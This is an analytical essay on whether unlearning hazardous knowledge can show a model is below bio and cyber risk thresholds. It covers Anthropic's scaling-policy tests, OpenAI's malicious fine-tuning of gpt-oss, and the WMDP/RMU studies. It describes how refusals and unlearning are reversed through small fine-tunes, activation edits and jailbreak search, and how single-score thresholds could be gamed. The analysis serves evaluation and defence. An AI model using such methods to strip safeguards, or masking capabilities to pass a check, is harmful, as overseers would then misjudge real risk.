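The second is elicitation. Anthropic said its testers should use models without safety mechanisms, such as training to refuse, that might hide a capability. Unlearning that only suppresses knowledge can hide one too, so by the rule's logic testers should undo it or test the model as it was before unlearning. But Anthropic didn't mention unlearning, and the minimum fine-tuning it required was for following instructions, using tools and refusing less. None of those would teach the model its biology again. A tester could meet that minimum without finding out that the knowledge comes back after an hour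 of training on virology papers. Anthropic did say, however, that testers should also consider the fine-tuning a realistic attacker could do.

Version 2.2 did contain a possible use for an unlearned model. If Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could temporarily switch users to a model that was less capable "in a particular domain". If temporary measures weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. An unlearned copy would suit either purpose if Anthropic could show that it was below the threshold.

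Version 3.4 omits most of these testing rules. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning about each threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the company now puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk. Therefore, no published score would guarantee that Anthropic would judge an unlearned model to be below CB-1.

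### What a low score can show

Anthropic used an unusually wide range of tests on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Its *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes knowledge questions about bioweapons, long virology tasks, virology questions with images, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, expert red-teaming, and an uplift trial. The tests differ a lot in how useful they would remain if the model had undergone unlearning.

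Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run and repeat. WMDP, the benchmark unlearning researchers use most, is multiple-choice. For a model that hasn't undergone unlearning, a low score is decent evidence of inability, because a model that can't pick the right answer from a list is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult project. A high score is much weaker evidence of ability, since plenty of students know the facts but couldn't make a weapon. After unlearning, a low score is also much weaker evidence of inability, because most unlearning methods train on text close to the subject of the questions.

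In long-form tasks, the model has to write out a plan or work through many steps, sometimes with software tools. A low score shows that the model failed with the tools and prompts the testers gave it, which may not be very good. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the effect was probably small.

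Unlearning creates another problem for tests that use long tasks. If a task has ten steps and unlearning removes the knowledge needed for one, the model may fail the whole task and score close to zero. A user who finds the missing step in a library could still get the model's help with the other nine. Testers can check for this by supplying each step in turn and seeing whether the model can continue.

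Troubleshooting questions describe or show an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for the cause. They are meant to test practical knowledge that rarely gets into textbooks, and they are hard even for experts. On one such exam, the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. A model with a low score probably couldn't help a novice work out why their cells kept dying, but it might still help them plan the project or understand the literature.

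Troubleshooting questions test unlearning more strictly than multiple-choice questions because they draw mostly on ordinary laboratory skill. If an unlearned model fails on questions about a dangerous virus but solves the same problems about a harmless one, it has probably learned to avoid the topic, and a user could get around that by changing the name of the virus. If it fails on both, unlearning may have removed the skill, but the model is also less useful to honest biologists.

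In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge how much its advice would help. They can follow up, change direction and notice fluent nonsense, so it is hard to prepare a model for them. A poor verdict shows only that these experts didn't find the model very useful in the time they had. Another expert might have got more out of it, and outsiders can't repeat the conversation. Experts also know things a novice doesn't, so a model can look more dangerous to them than it would be in a novice's hands, or less impressive than a novice would find it. Experts testing an unlearned model should know about the unlearning beforehand. Otherwise they may decide that the model is bad at virology and stop, when pasting in a single paper would have restored the ability.

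A controlled uplift trial matches the wording of the threshold most closely. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare how well they do. If the two groups do equally well, that is direct evidence that the model didn't help those people much with that task. Unlike the other evidence here, a trial doesn't require guessing how a test score relates to human performance, so it should hold up best for an unlearned model. But trials are slow and expensive, and most are too small to rule out much.

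### Claude Opus 4 and the 2.5-fold uplift

In Anthropic's trial with Opus 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, and those who had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet group's score.

Anthropic thought that a fivefold uplift over novices with 2023-level resources could bring significant additional risk, and that an uplift of up to about 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. The measured ratio was below both levels. Yet Anthropic concluded from its tests as a whole that it could not rule out the kind of uplift that calls for ASL-3, and it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki that Opus 4 had advised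 novices more effectively than earlier models, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to use it to synthesise something like COVID.

The caution looks reasonable given how imprecise the trial was. The scores for the internet and Opus 4 groups each had a margin of ±13 points. At the extremes, the ratio between them could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). Combining the margins this way exaggerates the range, but the range from a more careful calculation would still extend well above 2.8.

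If Anthropic had used unlearning on Opus 4 and repeated the trial, and the new group had scored 40%, the ratio would have fallen to an apparently comfortable 1.6. With the same margins of error and the same crude method, it could still have been as high as 4.4. A trial of this size could have supported a case that unlearning had worked, but it wouldn't have been enough on its own.

The score is also only an indirect measure of harm. Graders can award 63% to a plan that contains one fatal mistake, so a 2.5-fold rise in marks could correspond to a much smaller rise in successful attacks if the remaining mistakes are fatal.

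### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested people on laboratory work instead of written plans. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone on a series of tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

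The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, which is too few to prove that the models of 2025 gave novices no dangerous help. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore compatible with a model making novices much less likely to succeed or nearly tripling their chances.

Results on the individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate leans towards some uplift, but the interval includes both no uplift and an uplift as large as the one in Anthropic's planning trial,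 so the two trials don't really contradict each other.

An interval like this doesn't show whether a model meets a threshold worded as "significantly help". The trial found no evidence of danger, but it also did not exclude a near-tripling, so the conclusion depends on whether danger or safety has to be proven. Anthropic's rule in version 2.2 required proof of safety, so under that rule the trial could not have established that a model was below the threshold.

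The trial would be even less useful for checking whether unlearning had worked. The models that Hong and colleagues used still had their knowledge of biology and produced no measurable uplift on the main outcome, so the same result from an unlearned model would not show whether the unlearning had worked. To detect a true doubling from 6.6% at the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. A developer can't do that for every version of a model. A better design might give people easier tasks, where more of them succeed, and compare the original model, the unlearned copy and the internet alone.

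The models in this trial are also more than a year old, so the trial provides little evidence about what a novice could do with the Claude models of autumn 2026.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weaknesses that kept it below CB-2

By 2026, Anthropic had largely stopped arguing about the lower threshold, CB-1. *Section 2* describes Claude Mythos Preview as likely having crossed it. Later models seem to have inherited that classification. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi observed that Anthropic treats a new model as having passed any threshold that its predecessors passed. This default is sensible for models that keep improving, but it means an unlearned model would also be presumed to have crossed the threshold.

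The question is now whether models have crossed CB-2. In June, in *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2.

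Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reaches the same result. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across the tests from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. It had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic believed these weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

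Those weaknesses have little to do with biology. An independent assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that Anthropic based its decision on that model mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Similarly, Zvi noted that Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology, but Anthropic considered it weaker because it wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks.

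If this is right, biological unlearning is poorly suited to CB-2. Mediocre judgement keeps these models below the threshold, and every developer is trying hard to improve its models' judgement because customers pay for it. A future Claude could cross CB-2 without learning any new facts about pathogens. To prevent that through unlearning, Anthropic would have to remove so much biology that even a model with good judgement would stay below the threshold, which would take away much of the model's value to drug researchers. CB-1 looks like a more promising target, because novices lack facts and practical know-how, which are closer to what unlearning tries to remove.

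Unlearning may be useful even if it doesn't bring a model below the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it also treats as a CB-1 model, Anthropic used the protections from Opus 5, and Zvi's commentary suggests that these are lighter than Fable's. So two models in the same class can get different safeguards. A developer might reasonably give an unlearned model lighter filters, which would block fewer innocent questions, without claiming that the model had fallen below the threshold. The claim that lighter filters are enough is weaker than a claim of inability and much easier to defend.

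### Limits with a number in them

Some companies have set numerical thresholds. xAI, which develops the Grok models, said in its August 2025 risk management framework that, for malicious use, it would accept a model for deployment if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Magic said in 2024 that once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it would add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards to its policy before developing the models much further or releasing them publicly.

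With numbers like these, everyone can see whether the model has passed, the company can't quietly change its mind after seeing the result, and a team working on unlearning knows what to aim for. But the team can reach the target by lowering just one score. xAI's number measures how often the model answers, so a model that refuses would score as well as one that has forgotten the material, and so would a model that fails on the test queries but answers the same questions when they are reworded.

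Magic's number has the opposite problem. It measures general programming ability, as a sign that a model may be powerful enough to need closer attention, so removing all of a model's virology knowledge would hardly affect it. Unlearning could get a model under the limit only by making it worse at programming, the ability Magic sells. A determined team might target only the benchmark's style of problem and leave every dangerous capability in place. Nobody has accused either company of gaming its limit, but a limit that depends on one score gives little protection against it.

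### A moving target?

An obvious criticism of Anthropic's approach is that nobody could target a threshold defined with words like "significantly", which have no agreed size. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for CBRN-3 and that it kept a list of particular capabilities of concern. It treats the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes, so outside researchers who want to remove those capabilities can't find out what they are.

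The policy also keeps changing. Version 3.4 is the ninth since September 2023. Anthropic added CBRN-4 in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the novel weapons threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". A researcher who had spent 2025 removing nuclear knowledge from a model to get it below CBRN-3 would have found the next year that nuclear knowledge no longer counted. The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.4 commits to delay only in particular situations, such as a clear lead over competitors with a highly capable model.

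The complaint is stronger for CB-2 than for CB-1. Versions 2.2 and 3.4 both define CB-1 around someone with an undergraduate science degree and a dangerous intention, so an unlearning method that really stopped a model from helping that person would have counted under both. The revisions would mostly be a problem for a method built around the details of a particular test.

Defining the threshold in words also lets Anthropic's testers look beyond a single score, which is very useful when someone has deliberately made a model score low. If a developer lowers a model's score on one exam, the testers can use another exam, consult an expert, or ask whether the lower score has any bearing on real attackers. With a numerical limit, they would have to accept the result.

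Engineers still need numbers while they work, because the word "significantly" is too vague to train a model against. They could use published benchmarks as a guide during development and leave the final decision to people who choose their tests after the unlearning is finished, preferably without telling the engineers what the tests will be.

However, Anthropic can change the test and also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. A vague threshold is hard for an unlearning team to game, but Anthropic's management could interpret it generously. Version 3.4 guarantees a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from its public version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request a review in other cases. It would have good reason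 to do so if Anthropic ever claimed that unlearning had taken a model below CB-1.

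## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download their parameters, change them and run the result on their own hardware. OpenAI can respond to misuse on its own servers by closing the account, adding a filter or withdrawing the model, but it can do nothing about a copy on someone else's machine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put downloads of the larger model at over three million a month.

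Before releasing the model, OpenAI therefore had to work out how dangerous it could become after other people changed it. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then asked whether the result reached the High threshold of its Preparedness Framework. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's conclusions.

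### The threshold and the filtered data

In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. By August 2025, OpenAI's models were close to this threshold. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it but had treated ChatGPT Agent as High since July. In cybersecurity, it considered all of its released models well below High. It left self-improvement, the framework's third category, out of the fine-tuning test because gpt-oss was far from High and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

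OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model learned. It reused the filters from its earlier model GPT-4o for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

Halving the biology data doesn't seem to have achieved much. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general benchmarks but was trained without the same cut in biology data. They trained both models not to refuse and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two performed about equally well. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering, which seems slightly too strong. The models may differ in other ways, and the comparison mostly concerns the amount of biology in the training data, so it is weak evidence about filters aimed at hazardous documents. Controlled studies, in which researchers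 train otherwise identical models with and without the filtered text, are better evidence of whether filtering works.

### What the model can be made to do

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Those refusal rates describe the model as released, but an attacker with the weights can train the refusals away. In worst-case fine-tuning, which Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning, the developer fine-tunes the model as an attacker might and tests the result before release.

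OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. In the threshold formula, this describes the elicitation E(a) available to one fairly well-equipped actor.

OpenAI made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and others that also had extra training in biology or cybersecurity. It published only the general approach and kept the modified models private.

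On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts. A tester who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model was harmless, when it already had much of the relevant knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a web browser.

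The attacker in this test is much more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's threshold. That is reasonable for open weights, because one expert could fine-tune the model and post the result online for novices to use. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

### The results in biology

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with human experts on several tests, most of them harmless proxy tasks. It reports the model's exact scores mainly in charts, but also describes how they compare with the human scores.

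| Test | What the model must do | Human mark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | Write detailed answers about creating a threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile of PhDs); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Above the first, below the second |
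| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory protocol | 42% (median expert); 54% (OpenAI's higher expert mark) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in a protocol that isn't available online | 36.4% (80th percentile of PhDs) | Below |

The model knew a lot of biology but was worse than experts at diagnosing failed experiments. The argument that it falls below the High threshold therefore relies heavily on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI added that a text-only model would be less useful for laboratory work that requires visual information.

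OpenAI also compared the model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. In OpenAI's paper, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on every other internal biology test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), however, puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind a closed OpenAI model, apparently o3, on tacit knowledge.

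The difference may arise because the paper covers a near-final version of the model, while the model card covers the released one. Some of the margins of error are several points wide, so the results are best read as a tie.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. After wider testing that included expert red-teaming, SecureBio judged the model less reliable and less thorough than o3, according to OpenAI.

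### The results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning hardly helped in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking challenges, the fine-tuned model came within three points of o3, but its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also built five simulated networks for the models to attack from start to finish, and no model succeeded on any of them without help.

The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up on good ideas too early. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. This rough extrapolation suggests that persistence could matter. An attacker could make hundreds of attempts on a private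 copy of some software without the attention they would probably attract on a live system.

These results support an inability argument for gpt-oss, but the argument would not apply to a later model that was better at managing time and using tools.

### An absolute claim and a relative claim

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity even after the fine-tuning. This is an absolute claim about what the model can do. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, which is a relative claim about what the model adds to those already available.

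Only the absolute claim is an inability claim. If it is true, the attacker described in the test can't use gpt-oss to get the level of help that High describes. The relative claim could be true of a model far above High if people could already download an equally dangerous one. The relative claim might still be a sensible reason to release the model, since withholding it would prevent little harm, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

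The two claims are easy to confuse because OpenAI supported both by comparing models. For the absolute claim, it relied largely on o3, which it had already classed as below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better overall, so it should be below High too. The inference is reasonable, but any mistake in classifying o3 carries over to gpt-oss. It is also unclear how far below the threshold gpt-oss is, because neither document quantifies the distance for o3.

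For the relative claim, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss adds.

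The relative claim also depends on when the developer makes it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. This made the release of gpt-oss look less significant, although gpt-oss itself had not become any less dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High in small steps. Suppose that High corresponds to 60% on some test and the best open-weight model scores 50% (invented figures). If each new release raises the best score by two points, every developer can truthfully claim that its model adds little, yet the fifth release reaches the threshold. Developers would detect this if they checked each model's absolute score rather than only its gain over the previous best.

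### What the outside reviewers wanted

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. The company added more training on finding errors in protocols, updated an old virology test and introduced TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols a model can't look up online.

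The reviewers urged OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it provided a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. The criticism matters because ProtocolQA is one of the two tests on which the model clearly fell short of the experts. TroubleshootingBench partly addresses the criticism, because its material is more realistic and the model fell short there too.

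The reviewers also wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every task and keep the best one. OpenAI replied that it had tried similar methods on some tests and expected little gain from using them on the rest. Its cybersecurity results partly support this, since no extra method it tried there added more than four points. But a developer claiming to have found the worst case should probably try more methods than seem necessary.

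The third recommendation OpenAI declined concerned the relative claim. The reviewers suggested scoring each refusal by a closed model as zero, then measuring how far open models could fill those gaps. An attacker might choose gpt-oss over a stronger closed model because the closed model refuses. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse its harmless proxy tasks, so the calculation would reveal little. That is probably true, but it means those tasks can't measure one of the main reasons an attacker would want an open-weight model.

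### Applying the test to an unlearned model

A developer could test an unlearned model in a similar way, but the result would be harder to trust because an attacker could try to restore the original capability by training the model on the removed material.

OpenAI's test did not include that attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further training on the documents they had filtered out might have produced additional gains. They also suggest that adding biology data may not help attackers quickly, because halving it had made so little difference. That reasoning wouldn't apply to an unlearned model whose low score depended on the missing material. A worst-case test of unlearning would have to train the model on that material, and should give the original model the same fine-tuning for comparison. If the original reached High and the unlearned copy did not, the developer would have much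 better evidence that the unlearning had worked.

Fine-tuning is only one way to alter a model. People can also delete some of its parameters, merge it with another model or store its weights less precisely, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that worst-case analysis cover all of these. Casper and colleagues think that trying every attack would take too many resources, and point out that nobody yet knows which ones testers can safely skip. Results can also depend on the tester's choice of training data and settings. In mid-2026, researchers still had no rigorous way to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. OpenAI's scores are therefore lower bounds, although they are much more informative than the released model's scores.

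Because the weights are open, anyone with enough money and skill can test OpenAI's claim by fine-tuning gpt-oss themselves. If they proved the claim wrong, OpenAI could not recall the model.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

There is no clear sign that any developer justified an open-weight release in 2026 in the same way. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, though their survey mainly covers models up to 2025. Such tests were still uncommon in mid-2026.

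Outside testers have filled some of the gap. The nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The evaluation provides useful information about the model's risks, but it isn't a developer's case for releasing the model.

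A developer could now make the relative claim for a model much more capable than gpt-oss by comparing it with GLM-5.2. The absolute claim has become harder to make. OpenAI already treated GPT-5 as High in biology in August 2025, so an open-weight model a few months behind GPT-5.5 may well be above that threshold too. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High, and thought that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. To make an inability argument for such a model, a developer would have to remove the dangerous capability and show that an attacker could not restore it.

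## Unlearning on the WMDP benchmark and the return of removed knowledge

Researchers who try to remove hazardous knowledge from language models usually measure their success on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with an unlearning method called RMU, which lowered models' scores almost to the level of guessing. Within months, other researchers restored most of the lost score with very little effort.

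### The questions

WMDP contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so a model that guesses should score about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

The question writers asked about knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it, because a public list of questions about the material itself would help attackers. Experts also flagged questions that seemed too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues removed 122 of these from the biology set and kept them as a private test.

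The tester counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so a model can't get a low score just by refusing to help.

Li and colleagues take a low WMDP score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They wrote this about models in general, but they also designed the benchmark as a target for unlearning, which weakens the inference.

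### How RMU works

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text become useless to later layers, while its activations on ordinary text stay roughly the same.

The developer first collects one set of text for the model to forget and another for it to retain. For the biology text to forget, Li and colleagues used the research papers from which the WMDP questions had come. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used another language model to pick out passages with detailed offensive content. They had gathered general biology and computing texts for the model to retain, but used Wikipedia articles instead because RMU worked better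 when the two sets had little in common.

The developer then chooses one fairly early layer and a random direction u, which stays the same throughout training. Let M(t) be the activations of the model in training at that layer for token t, and M₀(t) the activations of the original model. The forget loss is

L_forget = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the hazardous text

The number c sets how large the target activations are. This loss is small when every hazardous token produces nearly the same large, meaningless vector. The retain loss is

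L_retain = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the ordinary text

It penalises the model for drifting away from the original on ordinary text. Training minimises the sum

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

where α controls how much weight the developer gives to preserving ordinary behaviour. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. Li and colleagues tried between 150 and 500 rounds of updates, a tiny amount of training compared with what it takes to build a model.

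A model could minimise this loss without losing any facts, by learning to recognise hazardous subjects and scrambling its activations whenever one comes up, while the facts stay intact in its other layers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, because it alters only three layers.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

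| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

This was a big improvement over earlier methods. None of the three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B lowered the biology score below 43.8%, and the one that reached 43.8% also lowered the model's MMLU score by seven points.

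Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but its scores fell much more in subjects close to the removed knowledge. Its virology score dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing, and its computer security score dropped from 65% to 45%. College biology fell by only five points. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

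The three models were small even in 2024, and these results are best read as the starting point for later work. The benchmark and the method remain standard, however. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP and compares its new method with RMU on Zephyr-7B and an even smaller model. The new method scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU. But RMU's WMDP scores were already close to guessing, so there is little to gain from lowering them further, and it matters much more whether the model still contains the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

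### Ten unrelated examples

Li and colleagues tested this themselves by training simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the unlearned models' activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also used an automated search for jailbreak prompts, which produced a hazardous answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. This was encouraging, although they tried the search on only one prompt each from biology and cybersecurity.

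When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts it was supposed to have forgotten, its WMDP score recovered. They considered this attack outside the scope of their method, because a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning last, after any fine-tuning by customers.

The result is also ambiguous, since the training texts may have taught the model the material again. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, removed most of this ambiguity by using attacks that teach the model little or nothing about the hazardous subject. They count unlearning as failed if even one such attack recovers a significant part of the score. They tested three versions of Zephyr-7B: the published RMU version, one unlearned with a second method called NPO, and one they trained to refuse questions on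 the same subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 examples from outside the hazardous material | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 examples of the hazardous material | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After altering activations, with the weights unchanged | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

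Ten examples from outside the hazardous material couldn't have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions about it, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered fully. The last row is stronger evidence that the RMU model kept the knowledge, because that attack returned the score to its original level without any training.

Before the attacks, refusal training had lowered the WMDP score slightly more than either unlearning method, so a low score did not show whether a model had forgotten the material or only learned to decline. After the attacks, the RMU model recovered more of its score than the refusal-trained model did. The NPO model resisted the attacks best, but its MMLU score was six points below the original model's.

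Most of these attacks require access to the weights, and RMU hardly hinders an attacker who has them. RMU's designers had only claimed to protect models that users reach through a company's servers. Even that protection is incomplete. Łucki and colleagues cite a study that recovered moderate amounts of knowledge from an RMU model through prompts alone.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

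*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a cleaner test of whether knowledge has been removed. Counting the training steps needed to restore a fact is inconclusive, because nobody knows in advance how many steps would indicate that the fact had survived.

The test uses facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of various twentieth-century events. The developer applies unlearning to all of them. The tester then divides them at random into two groups, T and V, retrains the model on T only, and asks about V. Retraining on T can make the model answer questions about dates again, but it can't supply the dates in V. If the model answers correctly on V, those facts must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

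Removal has a precise meaning here. Deeb and Roger give the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning had really removed the fact, then a world in which the answer was 1949 would have produced the same unlearned weights, apart from the randomness of training. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning procedure, this means

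I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the score on V after retraining serves as an estimate.

They ran the test on the language model Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. One of their sets came from WMDP, after they had filtered out overlapping questions and questions that tested skill, since the test needs separate facts. They compared the unlearned model with the original after both had received the same retraining:

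recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V) ÷ (original model's accuracy on V)

For every unlearning method tested, including RMU, the recovery rate was at least 88% when the model had learned the facts in its original training. The unlearning was limited so that it reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that knows nothing would get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model had scored 60% on V (an invented figure), a recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a score of about 53%, but guessing alone would give a rate of 42%. Measured above the level of guessing, the model would still have regained about 79% of what it knew.

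Deeb and Roger also tested made-up birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that information learned this way may be harder to recover after unlearning than information from the original training. Studies that teach a model invented facts and then remove them could therefore overstate how well a method would work on real hazardous knowledge.

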